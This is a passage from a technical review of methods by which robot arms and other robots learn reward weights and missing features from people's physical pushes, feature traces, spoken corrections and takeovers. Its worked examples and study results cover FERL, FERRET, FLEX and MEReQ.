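The one-feature rule responds to the observation that real users do not isolate exactly what they want to correct when they push a robot. The paper that introduced the rule starts from this observation in its abstract, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) reproduces in its news item *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018).

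Ideally, the robot would predict how changing each weight would alter its best path, then update the weight whose predicted change best matched the push. This takes too long during contact. Losey and colleagues instead assume that each weight mainly affects its own feature, so the robot only has to pick the feature that changed most. The assumption fails when the robot has to avoid a laptop, because lowering the laptop weight also lengthens the path.

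A simulated person wanted the cup carried lower but also tended to pull the arm towards their own body. Over 100 runs, this person had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps with the full update and 3.56 with the one-feature rule. The extra corrections mostly undid what the robot had wrongly learned about distance from the person. When the person pushed precisely, the two rules performed identically.

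Twelve people, eleven of them with technical backgrounds, then tried both rules on the JACO2. In one task only the height weight was wrong, and in the other the weights for both height and cup angle were wrong. The researchers told the participants which rule the robot was using and how it worked.

When two weights were wrong, the one-feature rule ended closer to the true reward. When only one was wrong, it protected the cup-angle weight, which had been right from the start, but did significantly worse at fixing the height. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt they had less to undo. But it did not reduce the time or force people needed for corrections, and the regret of the paths the arm followed did not differ overall. The rule mainly improves the final weights, which matters if the robot will use them in later tasks.

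### How far one push should move a weight

Both rules use the same step size for a weight the robot has good evidence about and a weight it has merely guessed. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, replace the step size with the gain of a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining an estimate with noisy measurements. The robot keeps a variance for each weight, along with how errors in different weights are related. In the simplest case, where each weight affects only its own feature and does so one for one, the gain for a weight with variance P is

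$$K = \frac{P}{P + N}$$

where N is the variance of the noise in people's corrections. After the update, the variance shrinks to (1 − K)P.

Suppose the length weight in the worked example has a variance of 0.01, because earlier tasks left little uncertainty about it, and the laptop weight has a variance of 1. With N = 4, the gains are about 0.0025 and 0.2. The same push then gives weights of −0.995 and −0.6. This is almost the same result as the one-feature rule gives, but the robot doesn't have to guess which feature the person meant. Even if the person pushed the arm along the wide detour where that rule failed, the length weight would barely change.

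The variances can also make the robot more careful once the person has left. Losey and O'Malley have the robot consider weights one standard deviation either side of its estimates and plan for the least favourable set. After the single push, the laptop weight has a standard deviation of 0.89, so the robot plans as if the weight were about −1.5. It takes the detour, although its best estimate still slightly favours the path past the laptop. This is a sensible default for a hazard that someone has pointed out only once. The robot can also use the variances to choose the practice scenes that will teach it the most. A scene with the laptop far from the planned path teaches it little, because a local push to that path hardly changes the laptop count.

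In simulations with 48 arrangements of laptop, table and starting position, the Kalman filter learned faster than the fixed step size, even though the simulated person's corrections broke the filter's assumptions about noise. Losey and O'Malley did not test it with real people. The variances also do not reveal that a feature is missing, because such methods compare the known explanations without checking whether any of them is right, as Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*.

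A hard push can also make the robot's weights less accurate. Suppose the true weights in the worked example are −1 and −1.2. The original push reduces the distance between the robot's weights and the true weights from 1.2 to 0.72. If the person pushes the arm harder, giving counts of 16 and 0, the full update produces weights of +0.2 and −0.8. These are 1.26 from the true weights, further than before the push, and the positive first weight now rewards long paths.

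Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, found this sensitivity in a simulated pendulum. Corrections of one size led to stable learning, but corrections 25% larger sent the error up sharply just as the robot was about to get the task right. Their remedy is to ignore the size of a correction and use only its direction. If R* is the reward the person has in mind and a is the correction to the robot's control inputs, the method assumes only that

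$$\nabla R^* \cdot a > 0$$

which means that a small movement in that direction would improve the reward. At any moment, half of all possible corrections satisfy this. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the condition rules out every set of weights on one side of a line, or of a plane if there are more features.

For example, the laptop weight might lie between −4 and 4, with a current guess of 0, and the robot might plan a straight path. A tiny sideways push barely lengthens this path, which is already the shortest, so it mainly changes how close the arm is to the laptop. If the push improved the path, the weight must be negative, so the robot discards the upper half of the range and tries −2. If the arm now swings too wide and the person pushes it back, the weight must be above −2, and the next guess is −1. Pushing too hard does no harm because the robot never uses the force.

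Seventeen people tested the method in two simulated games. They used a keyboard to correct a robot arm that had to reach past an obstacle and a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that had to fly through a gate. The table compares the method with the update of Bajcsy and colleagues, for which the length of a key press set the size of the correction.

| Game | Success, direction only | Success, with size | Corrections per success, direction only | Corrections per success, with size |
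|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 98% | 80% | 3.66 | 11.21 |
| Quadrotor | 94% | 82% | 3.27 | 12.20 |

The difference in the number of corrections is large, but using key presses to make the corrections may exaggerate it. People holding a real arm can feel how hard they are pushing, whereas the players had to learn how long to hold a key.

In a single demonstration on a real quadrotor, a small Parrot Mambo, a newcomer taught the drone to fly through a gate after practising in the game. On the third flight, the person saw that the drone was about to hit the left pillar and pressed a key to steer it away. The drone then detected the coming collision and made an emergency stop before completing the manoeuvre. The correction still counted, because the update needs only a direction and the point on the path where the person gave it. The drone flew through the gate on the fourth flight, after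 three corrections in total.

Jin and colleagues' robots start again after each update, so a correction improves the next attempt, not the current one. The robots also have no feature for the obstacle or the gate. Their rewards are built from the arm's joint angles or the drone's coordinates, so the weights steer them relative to fixed positions. If someone moved the gate, the drone would still fly to where it used to be. Each update also permanently narrows the range of possible weights. The method can average several corrections before each cut, but if the average points the wrong way, the robot discards the true weights and can't recover them.

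Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, keep the original update but add a learned term that compensates for clumsy pushes. If e is the difference between the true weights and the current ones, and g is the total update including the learned term, the weights get closer to the truth whenever

$$\alpha^2 \lVert g \rVert^2 - 2\alpha\,(e \cdot g) < 0$$

The hard shove in the example fails this test, with a value of +0.16. Before the robot goes into use, the designers simulate many people with different preferences and noisy pushes, and train a neural network to make the left side as negative as possible across all of them. During use nobody knows e, so the network uses only the robot's state, its current weights and the actions of the person and robot.

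The designers supply the training data as a list of likely preferences. For a cup and a laptop, the list might have two entries: the person wants the arm to avoid the laptop, or the person does not care. The network then shifts the interpretation of ambiguous pushes towards one of these preferences. Its contribution is never larger than the original update, so that the person's correction still has some influence.

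Twelve people used StROL to correct a seven-joint Franka arm as it carried a cup past a plate and a pitcher of water. They spent less time correcting the arm with StROL than with the one-feature rule or a method that ignores pushes that no known feature explains, and the arm's final paths had lower regret. Some participants gave up after a few corrections with the two older methods. One of the three tasks, staying away from every object while keeping the cup upright, was not on the designers' list, but the reported averages combine it with the two listed tasks.

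In simulations, StROL did no better than the older rules when people's preferences did not match the list. Mehta and colleagues also warn that without the limit on its size, the learned term could prevent people from teaching the robot anything the designers had not expected, which often includes new hazards. If the list contains only people who don't mind the arm passing over the laptop, the network will tend to discount a push away from it.

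### Combining several corrections

Except for averaging, all the update rules so far treat pushes as separate pieces of evidence. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021), Li, Canberk and colleagues studied a task where this fails. Two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards a wet patch of table. A person can push only one arm at a time, and pushing the first arm away from the wet patch squeezes or stretches the bag until the person has moved the second. Taken alone, the first push suggests the person does not care about the bag.

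Their method scores the whole sequence. Each push bends the path left by the one before, and after K pushes a candidate reward has accumulated the evidence

$$D(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \rho^{K-i} R(\xi_h^i; \theta) - \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lVert a_i \rVert^2$$

The first sum adds the rewards of the successive bent paths, with ρ giving earlier ones less weight, and the second subtracts the person's effort. The robot compares this total with the best total that any sequence of K pushes could reach under the same reward. Even the best sequence for keeping the bag intact includes a moment of squeezing, so the first push is no longer strong evidence against the person wanting the bag intact.

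Nine people each gave five sequences of corrections to a pair of Franka arms, and the robot had to identify the right reward from three candidates. It succeeded 82% of the time when it used the sequence as a whole, 53% when it used only the final path, and 31%, no better than guessing, when it treated each push independently. In an online study with 15 people, where simulated robots also had to avoid a danger zone, the final path was about as informative as the sequence for a single robot but much less so for a pair. The simpler methods may therefore be enough for one arm and one laptop.

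Finding the best sequence is slow because it involves choosing both when and how to push. The robot therefore does this calculation in advance for each candidate reward and starting path. It cannot learn about a hazard this way if none of the candidates include it, however consistently the person pushes.

People can also teach a robot in ways other than pushing it. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes a factory worker who guides an arm through attaching a chair leg, later corrects the angle of the leg, and finally ranks several of the robot's attempts. The method turns all three kinds of input into comparisons between paths. For a demonstration or correction, it generates slightly altered versions of the person's path and trains a group of neural networks to score the original higher.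 A ranking supplies comparisons directly, and the robot can ask for one where it is most uncertain. An optimiser then finds the path with the highest score, without the trial and error of reinforcement learning.

In experiments with simulated and real users, this method learned manipulation tasks more accurately than earlier methods, particularly tasks the designers had not anticipated. Because nobody has to list the features beforehand, a push away from a laptop can lower the score of nearby positions even if the reward contains no laptop feature. However, the networks need the laptop's position as an input. Without it, they can learn to avoid that part of the table but can't adjust when someone moves the laptop.

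## A danger for which the robot has no feature

When a person pushes a robot arm away from a laptop and the robot has no feature for the laptop, it will usually attribute the push to some other feature, such as cup height. To learn about the laptop, it must detect that none of its features explains the push, then acquire one that does. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, worked on both steps between 2018 and 2022. Later work has studied how the robot can tell which object a correction concerns, a problem the Berkeley research left open.

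### Detecting a push that no feature explains

Most methods fix β, the noisily rational model's measure of a person's reliability, in advance. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, had the robot infer it together with the weights:

$$b'(\theta, \beta) \propto P(\xi \mid \theta, \beta)\, b(\theta, \beta)$$

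Here P is the model's probability of the person's path ξ, and b and b′ are the robot's beliefs in each combination of weights and β before and after it sees that path. If the path looks sensible under some set of weights, those weights fit best with a high β. If it looks poor under every set of weights, the best fit is a β near zero, which describes someone choosing at random. People rarely correct a robot at random, so a low β under all weights suggests that the reward lacks the feature they care about.

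Suppose there are three paths over the tabletop. The straight path has length 3 and height 2, the lower path has length 4 and height 1, and the path around the laptop has length 4 and height 2. The robot's only features are length and height, and neither can have a positive weight. The table shows the probability that a person would choose the lower path or the path around the laptop.

| Weights on length and height | Lower path, β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 | Round the laptop, β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
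|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 0 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| −0.71 and −0.71 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 0 and −1 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

If the person guides the arm along the lower path, a weight on height with β = 3 explains the choice well. If the person guides it round the laptop, the probability of that path falls as β rises in every row, so β = 0 fits best whatever the weights are. If the robot starts with equal belief in all nine combinations, the path round the laptop raises its belief in β = 0 from 33% to 57% and leaves its belief in each set of weights at about 33%. The robot therefore becomes more confident that it cannot explain the path, without inferring a false preference about height or length.

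The weight vector in each row has length one. Doubling all the weights and halving β gives the same probabilities, so values of β are comparable only if the weight vectors have a fixed length.

Checking every combination is practical for full demonstrations, which the robot can process afterwards. Bobu and colleagues used 19 sets of weights, nine values of β and 1,500 sampled paths. During a push there is no time for this, so they used a shortcut that compares the person's push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

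$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

The person's push is u, the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the robot's features is u\*, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ sets how much the person is assumed to mind the effort. Suppose height is the robot's only feature. A push of 3 units down and 1 sideways has a squared size of 10. Pushing 3 units straight down would have had the same effect on height with a squared size of 9, so the difference is 1. For a push of 3 units down and 4 sideways, the difference is 25 − 9 = 16, so β is sixteen times lower, and the person must have had some reason other than height for pushing sideways.

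β also falls as the person pushes harder. If the person in this example pushed twice as hard in the same direction, β would fall to a quarter of its value. A firm push, which people are likely to give when a danger is close, therefore looks harder to explain than a gentle one.

The robot next converts β into a probability p that the known features explain the push. It does this using recorded pushes for which the researchers knew what each person was trying to correct. The usual single-step weight update then becomes, approximately,

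$$\theta^{\text{new}} = \theta^{\text{old}} + \alpha\, p\,\big(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\big)$$

so a push that the robot can't explain barely changes the weights.

### How well confidence separated the pushes

The recorded pushes came from 12 people who were asked to correct a JACO arm as it followed a fixed path. Each person tried to change the cup's height, its angle or its distance from their body. Because the arm was not learning, the researchers could later compute what β would have been if the robot had known about different features.

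β was significantly higher for pushes about a feature the robot knew (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017) and close to zero for pushes about one it didn't. But β varied widely among pushes about known features, because some people corrected more precisely than others. Going by the test statistic, whether the robot knew the feature accounts for only about 2% of the variation in β. One low value is therefore weak evidence that the robot lacks a feature, and if it asked for a new one after every low value, it would often be reacting to a clumsy push.

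Full demonstrations from another 12 people gave clearer results. When people steered the cup away from a laptop and the robot had a laptop feature, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weight. β was low under all weights when people kept the cup away from their bodies, for which the robot had no feature.

The method failed when the person was in a different position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. For a new hazard this is the worst kind of error, because the robot would not ask for help. If someone later took the laptop away, the robot would have no reason to avoid the person.

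The robot can also raise a false alarm when it has the feature. Its height feature added up the distance from the table over the whole path, so the ideal demonstration was to lower the cup to the table immediately and keep it there. Most people lowered it gradually, so the robot treated their demonstrations as noisy. It identified the right weight only after combining all 12 demonstrations.

In another study, 12 people, 10 of them with technical backgrounds, corrected the arm while it was learning. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β gave significantly lower regret than keeping β fixed (p = 0.001), and participants noticed less unintended learning. When the robot had the feature, the two methods performed about equally well.

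But participants did not rate the robot any higher for completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is unsurprising, since a robot that discounts a push it cannot explain keeps its old reward and goes back to carrying coffee over the laptop. Bobu and colleagues suggest that in collaborative work the robot could instead stop and ask for clarification, which seems a better response to a possible danger.

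A low β also doesn't distinguish between a reward that lacks a feature and a noisily rational model that describes the person poorly. The more features the robot has, the more likely one of them is to fit a push by coincidence, so a robot with many features needs more varied corrections to detect that one is missing.

### Teaching the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (FERL), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) had the robot ask the person to teach it the missing feature when β is low. The robot asks for feature traces rather than more demonstrations of the task, because demonstrations mix avoiding the laptop with everything else the person is trying to do. The person places the arm where the missing feature is strongest, such as directly above the laptop, and guides it away until they are comfortable with the distance. They repeat this in several directions and from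 several heights.

A small neural network φ then learns to turn the positions of the robot's joints and the objects into a feature value. The value should fall along each trace, so for an earlier state s and a later state s′, training increases the probability

$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\varphi(s)}}{e^{\varphi(s)} + e^{\varphi(s')}}$$

If the network gives the earlier state 0.9 and the later one 0.1, this probability is 0.69. If the values are swapped, the probability is 0.31 and training pushes the values towards the right order.

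Ordering the states within each trace is not enough, because the network could give one trace values from 0.9 to 0.6 and another values from 0.4 to 0.1, even though both started above the laptop and ended at a safe distance. The method therefore also trains the network to give any two traces the same starting value and the same ending value. If a trace does not cover the full range, the person can add a rating for its start or end.

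A few traces produce a lot of training data. A trace with n states contains n(n − 1)/2 ordered pairs, and the traces in the main experiments averaged 39 states, which gives 741 pairs each. Ten such traces provide 7,410 ordered pairs, as well as 45 ties between starts and 45 between ends. To stop the ordered pairs from swamping these 90 ties, the researchers entered each tie several times and gave it ten times the weight. (The longer journal version, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, puts the average at 31 states, which would give 4,650 ordered pairs.)

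Most of these 7,410 pairs are redundant. Comparing each state in a trace with the next takes 38 comparisons and is enough to order all 39 states, and ten traces over the same patch of table would teach the network little more than one. The main saving is in human effort, since the person moves the arm ten times and never has to say how dangerous a particular position is.

Once the network has learned the feature from the traces, the robot adds it to the reward with a weight of zero and returns to the push it could not explain. It can now compute how much that push reduced the feature count, which measures closeness to the laptop. If the count fell from 4 to 1 and the step size is 0.2, the new weight is 0.2 × (1 − 4) = −0.6. The weight is negative because the push showed that the person wants the robot to stay farther from the laptop.

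Recording a feature trace for a danger can itself be dangerous, because each trace has to start where the danger is greatest. Starting with an empty cup over a laptop is harmless, but starting with a knife next to someone's face could injure them. Ngui and colleagues collect traces in extended reality, where a person can put a virtual arm in a dangerous position without risk.

### Experiments with FERL

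The researchers themselves first taught six features to a real JACO arm and tested each on 10,000 positions within the arm's reach, many far from any trace. Four traces were enough for simple features such as height above the table and horizontal distance from a laptop. A feature that discouraged passing between two objects was harder, and the network learned only its general shape. The network needed traces with the laptop in several places to handle a laptop that might be anywhere on the table.

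When the network received both positions and orientations as inputs, it often learned chance correlations between them. The main results therefore come from networks that received only one or the other. An automatic procedure for choosing between the two was right about 85% of the time.

The main experiment used three tasks on the arm. In each, the robot lacked one feature: distance from the laptop, height above the table, or distance from a person, with more room required in front of the person than at the sides. The ground-truth reward gave the missing feature and one known feature equal negative weights and ignored the cup's angle. The baseline was deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a network learns the whole reward from demonstrations. The researchers also gave this network the known features, and its demonstrations averaged 61 states, longer than the traces.

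FERL learned a reward closer to the ground truth than deep inverse reinforcement learning did for every amount of data (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001). FERL's error fell as it received more traces, whereas deep inverse reinforcement learning did not improve steadily with up to ten demonstrations. The researchers then used each reward to plan paths for 100 pairs of start and goal positions, and FERL's paths scored better under the ground truth (F(1,596) = 14.98, p = 0.0001).

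The advantage is much larger for the reward than for the paths. Judging from the test statistics, the choice of method accounts for about 36% of the variation in reward error, after allowing for the other factors, but only about 2% of the variation in path scores. One likely reason is that reward error is measured over the arm's whole reach, including places such as the space above the laptop, where traces start but good demonstrations never go. A robot that always starts in a sensible position and plans well may hardly need the extra accuracy. It matters more if someone leaves the arm in a bad position, or if another feature pulls its path towards the danger.

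Twelve other people then tried to teach the robot the laptop, table and person features. The pandemic prevented them from using the real arm, so they dragged a simulated one with a cursor and gave ten traces per feature. All 12 had technical backgrounds, and 11 were men. Their features were much closer to the researchers' than to an untrained network's. The difference between users and researchers was not significant (p = 0.096), but such a small sample is poor evidence that the two groups taught equally well. Several participants knew which traces they wanted to give but found them frustrating to produce with a mouse.

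Rewards built from these features were still closer to the ground truth than those that deep inverse reinforcement learning produced from expert demonstrations on the real arm (F(1,62) = 41.2, p < 0.0001). The researchers supplied the pushes that set the weights, so the study tested participants only on teaching the features.

The participants had also been told which feature to teach. Someone who has just pushed a robot away from an unexpected hazard has to work out what bothered them and how to show it. Bobu and colleagues think it fair to assume the person knows what bothered them, since the push prompted the lesson, but they did not test this. They also expect people would not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort.

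The method also handles sharp boundaries poorly, and many dangers have them. For example, a cup is safe on one side of a table's edge and falls on the other. Values along a trace across that edge should stay constant on each side and drop suddenly between them, but the training rule treats every earlier state as worse than every later one, so the learned values tend to change gradually. People can work around this by choosing traces carefully, though the researchers expect them to find it cumbersome.

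The journal version also tested a robot that started with no features and learned up to three before learning their weights from demonstrations. This generally worked better than deep inverse reinforcement learning when the researchers had taught the features, but it had no reliable advantage with features from the user study, perhaps because errors in several features add up. Bobu and colleagues conclude that the robot needs a way to reject a badly learned feature. They suggest checking whether the new feature raises β for the person's input, or showing the person how the robot would now behave. Both checks would be useful before a robot relied on a feature learned from ten hurried traces to avoid a hazard.

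### Which object did the person mean?

Even a perfectly accurate trace can leave the hazard uncertain. Suppose a cup stands 10 centimetres to the right of a laptop, and a person moves the arm from above the laptop to 30 centimetres to its left. The arm's distance from the laptop grows from 0 to 30 centimetres, and from the cup, from 10 to 40. The feature would fall along the whole trace whether the hazard was the laptop or the cup.

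FERRET, the method that Ngui and colleagues published in October 2026, also accepts traces in which the person edits the scene. The robot's motion stays fixed while the person slides the laptop away from the robot. The distance to the laptop grows while the distance to the cup stays the same, so the improvement can't be due to the cup.

To use such traces, a model has to represent objects separately. FERRET's relational model describes each object o by a list r_o, which includes the position of the robot's hand relative to the object, the object's type and properties such as whether it is open or fragile. One network g scores every object, and the model combines the scores:

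$$\varphi = \text{softplus}\left(\tau \log \sum_{o} e^{g(r_o)/\tau}\right)$$

The logarithm of the sum acts as a soft maximum. With τ = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, scores of 2 for the laptop and 0 for the cup combine to 2.01, so the laptop's score almost entirely determines the result. The softplus function keeps this result positive, and the model then rescales it to between 0 and 1. Because the laptop's score depends only on relative positions, sliding the laptop to the left has the same effect on it as moving the hand to the right.

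Two other versions, Graph and SoftGraph, receive the scene as a network of linked points and have to learn the useful relations themselves. The table compares all the models with FERL on the task of avoiding the laptop.

| Model | Laptop alone, arm moves | Laptop alone, laptop moves | Cup beside laptop, arm moves | Cup beside laptop, laptop moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERL | Learns the feature | Finds small areas above the laptop | Marks where both objects first stood | Does not link the feature to the laptop |
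| Relational | Learns the feature | Learns the feature | Marks where both objects first stood | Close to the true feature |
| Graph and SoftGraph | Learn it, though Graph needs more traces | Mark too wide an area | Mark where both objects first stood | Mark too wide an area |

In the test with the cup, the laptop stood somewhere new. After traces in which the arm moved, every model still marked the laptop's old location, so the robot would have avoided an empty patch of table and could have carried coffee over the laptop. Scene edits fixed this only for the relational model. The graph models marked wide areas, which is a safer error, but on a crowded table this could leave the arm no room to move.

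The graph models did better than the relational model at telling open cups from closed ones. For this test, the researchers added "no preference" traces, along which the feature should stay constant. No model was the best choice for both problems, though a robot in a real kitchen would face both.

The evidence is preliminary because the researchers provided the traces themselves and used five random seeds for each number of traces. Ordinary users might not think to move the laptop when the robot seems to be the problem. Some hazards, such as a stove or a staircase, can be moved only in a virtual scene. Scene edits also don't show how users want the robot itself to move, such as how fast, so they can supplement pushes but not replace them.

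### A missing feature or a badly learned one

A robot that has learned to avoid a laptop can still lack a feature that explains a push away from it. FERL's network takes raw coordinates as input, so if the laptop never moved during training, the network may have learned to avoid one part of the table rather than the laptop. When someone moves the laptop, the next push gets a low β and the robot asks for a new feature. Over time, it would collect a near-duplicate feature for each place the laptop had been, making it more likely that one of them fits some future push by chance.

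*Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) adds a check before the robot asks for help. The robot shifts its planned path and the corrected path back to where the object stood during training, and recomputes β there for each feature. If β is now high for some feature, that feature belongs to the object, and the robot moves it to the object's new position. If β stays low for every feature, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature.

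In one simulated example, a JACO arm had learned one feature for a laptop and one for a vase, but had not matched the features to the objects. Someone then moved the laptop, and a person pushed the arm away from its new position. Both features had a count of zero on the planned and corrected paths, so neither explained the push. After the shift, the laptop feature's count was 20.13 on the planned path and 18.6 on the corrected one. The push was an efficient way to achieve that reduction, so the feature's β was high. The vase feature's count stayed at zero, which would have required no push, so its β was low. The robot inferred that the laptop feature should move with the laptop.

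This is a worked example, with no user study or success rate. The check assumes that each correction concerns one feature and that the robot knows which object has moved, although it can try several candidates if it does not. Lourenço and colleagues suggest extending the check to unfamiliar objects. A robot that encounters a phone for the first time could test whether its laptop feature explains a push away from the phone, and copy the feature if so. This could save a person from having to teach the robot a new feature, but they did not try it.

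If a feature was wrong from the start because the person gave too few traces, the check can't repair it. FERRET's relational model should need the check less often because it measures the hand's position relative to each object, so its feature moves with the laptop.

The robot may also have an adequate feature that its teachers neglected, as the busy demonstrator neglected the laptop. Merker and colleagues look for this case by measuring how much each feature varies across demonstrations. Because the threshold for wide variation differs between features, the robot compares each feature's variation with that in simulated demonstrations that either pursue or ignore the feature. This method checks only features the robot already has, so it would detect that the demonstrator neglected the laptop only if the robot had a feature for it.

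### Adding a feature from a spoken correction

A person can identify the laptop in words, without providing any traces. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from MIT and New York University, describes FLEX, a method that edits the robot's features in response to a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model first checks whether the existing features cover the correction, which is what β is used for when the correction is a push. If they do not, the model names a new feature and writes the code to compute it.

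The language model then infers whether the person's concern goes beyond what they said. It might broaden the laptop feature to cover all electronic devices, so that the robot also avoids a phone nobody has mentioned. Finally, it removes features it classifies as irrelevant, such as distance from a bowl. FLEX uses language only to select features and learns their weights from demonstrations.

The broadening step makes a clear difference in simulation. In a small grid world, an earlier method that can only add features scored 1.00 when the correction called for a new feature, but 0.59 when it called for broadening an existing one. On this scale, 0 is the worst possible path and 1.00 is a perfect score.

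Unlike a trace, a spoken correction about a hazard doesn't require anyone to hold the arm in a dangerous position, and the word "laptop" makes clear that the hazard isn't the cup. But the code can use only objects and properties that the robot perceives, so the correction doesn't help if the camera misses the laptop. Removing features is also risky. If someone warns the robot about a laptop without mentioning the hot stove, the language model might treat the stove as irrelevant, and the robot would lose a penalty it still needs.

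## Takeovers that add a correction to an existing reward

When FLEX removes a feature, the robot loses that feature's penalty. A robot can avoid this by keeping its old reward unchanged and adding a second, learned term. Researchers call this term a residual reward because it accounts for the difference between the robot's current reward and the one the person wants. *MEREQ* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024; revised 2025) learns such a term from takeovers.

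### The case for learning only the difference

A takeover mostly provides evidence about what the robot was doing wrong. Suppose a car already avoids collisions and keeps up its speed, and a passenger takes the wheel only to move it into the right-hand lane. Those few seconds of driving contain no collisions and give little evidence of how bad the passenger thinks a collision would be. A learner that rebuilt the entire reward from them would have to relearn the collision penalty from that weak evidence.

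Chen and colleagues tested a learner that applied maximum-entropy learning to the takeovers and used the robot's existing policy only as a starting point. In a simulated bottle-pushing task, starting from that policy helped for only one round. After the first update, the expert had to intervene as often as with a robot that had started from a random policy.

Their own method, MEReQ, writes the person's reward as

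$$r_{\text{person}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \theta_R \cdot f_R(s,a)$$

Here r is the old reward, f_R lists the features on which the person may disagree with it, and θ_R holds the weights of those features, which start at zero. The robot needs only a policy that does well under r, not r itself. This suits robots trained by imitation, because nobody wrote down their reward.

MEReQ finds θ_R with the noisily rational model, treating each takeover as a path the person chose. For takeovers ξ₁ to ξₙ, the log-probability is

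$$L(\theta_R) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \Big[ r(\xi_k) + \theta_R \cdot \Phi_R(\xi_k) - \log Z_k(\theta_R) \Big]$$

where Φ_R(ξ_k) holds the residual feature counts. The old reward of a takeover, r(ξ_k), does not depend on θ_R, so it vanishes on differentiation:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_R} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \Phi_R(\xi_k) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi_R(\xi)\big]$$

This is the Husky's rule, the person's count minus the expected count, applied only to the residual features. The old reward still influences the expected count because it affects which paths a person would choose. The robot's current policy combines the old reward with the residual learned so far, so the robot can estimate the expected count by running that policy in a simulator. MEReQ averages the count per step over whole simulated runs and multiplies that average by the number of steps the person was in control.

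For example, a feature might be 1 in the right-hand lane, 0.5 in the middle lane and 0 in the left-hand lane. If the person drives for 20 steps with an average of 0.9, the person's count is 18. If the current policy averages 0.4 in the simulator, the expected count is 8. The gradient is the difference, +10, so the weight rises until the simulated car also averages 0.9.

### Changing the policy without the old reward

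The robot now has a residual reward but cannot add it to the old reward, because it doesn't know the old reward. *Residual Q-Learning* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2023) solved this problem for cases where a designer supplies the residual reward. MEReQ uses the same solution with a residual reward learned from a person.

Their method assumes that the old policy is itself noisily rational. It chooses action a in state s with probability

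$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)}{Z_s}$$

Q(s, a) is the action's long-term value, its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The temperature α sets how random the choices are, so it corresponds to 1/β. Taking logarithms gives Q(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + α log Z_s, so the policy's probabilities determine the values of the actions in a state up to an additive constant.

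The value of an action under the old reward is r plus a term for the future. Under the new reward it is r plus the residual r_R plus another such term. Subtracting one from the other removes r, and the constants cancel too. If both policies have the same temperature, the difference Q_R satisfies

$$Q_R(s,a) = r_R(s,a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\alpha \log \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, e^{Q_R(s',a')/\alpha}\Big]$$

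where γ is the discount on future reward and s′ is the next state. Everything on the right is either known or something the robot can sample. The new policy is the old one, reweighted:

$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{Q_R(s,a)/\alpha}$$

In the coffee example, the path over the laptop scored −3 and the path around it scored −4 before the laptop had a weight. With α = 1, the old policy takes the direct path 73% of the time and the detour 27%. A residual of −3 for crossing the laptop multiplies the direct path's share by e⁻³, or about 0.05. The robot can make this update without being given the old reward's penalty on path length. After rescaling, it takes the detour 88% of the time, the same as it would with the complete reward.

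Even after this multiplication, a very rare manoeuvre can remain rare. If the old policy takes the detour only once in a million attempts, the same residual raises this to about once in 50,000. The residual would have to reach about −14 before the robot took the detour half the time. Avoiding a new hazard often requires a manoeuvre the robot hardly ever made before, so a penalty with the right sign and a reasonable size can still be too weak to change the robot's behaviour.

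### One round of learning

MEReQ alternates between supervised runs and training in simulation. The person watches the robot work, takes control when its behaviour is unacceptable and lets go when satisfied. The robot then computes the intervention rate, the share of time steps when the person was in control. If the rate is below a chosen threshold, such as 5%, learning ends. Otherwise, the robot estimates the gradient in the simulator, adjusts the residual weights, updates its policy with residual Q-learning and repeats these steps until the gradient is small. The next supervised run tests the new policy.

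The reward changes between rounds, so a takeover, unlike a push on the JACO2 arm, does not affect the rest of the movement. Chen and colleagues list delays from the simulated training as one of the method's limitations, and suggest running simulations in parallel or learning from recorded data.

MEReQ also learns from periods when nobody intervened. It treats the first part of each uninterrupted stretch of robot control as good enough and adds it to the person's own driving as evidence. It leaves out the last part, which may have contained the behaviour that prompted the takeover. If it left out the last 20%, for instance, it would keep the first 40 steps of a 50-step stretch.

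These extra steps lower the target. Suppose the robot in the lane example also has 40 uncorrected steps with an average of 0.6. Combined with the passenger's 20 steps at 0.9, the average is 0.7, so the weight stops rising when the simulated car averages 0.7. The lower target is sensible if the passenger is content with the middle lane some of the time. If the passenger was just slow to react, the robot has learned too weak a preference and will need further takeovers.

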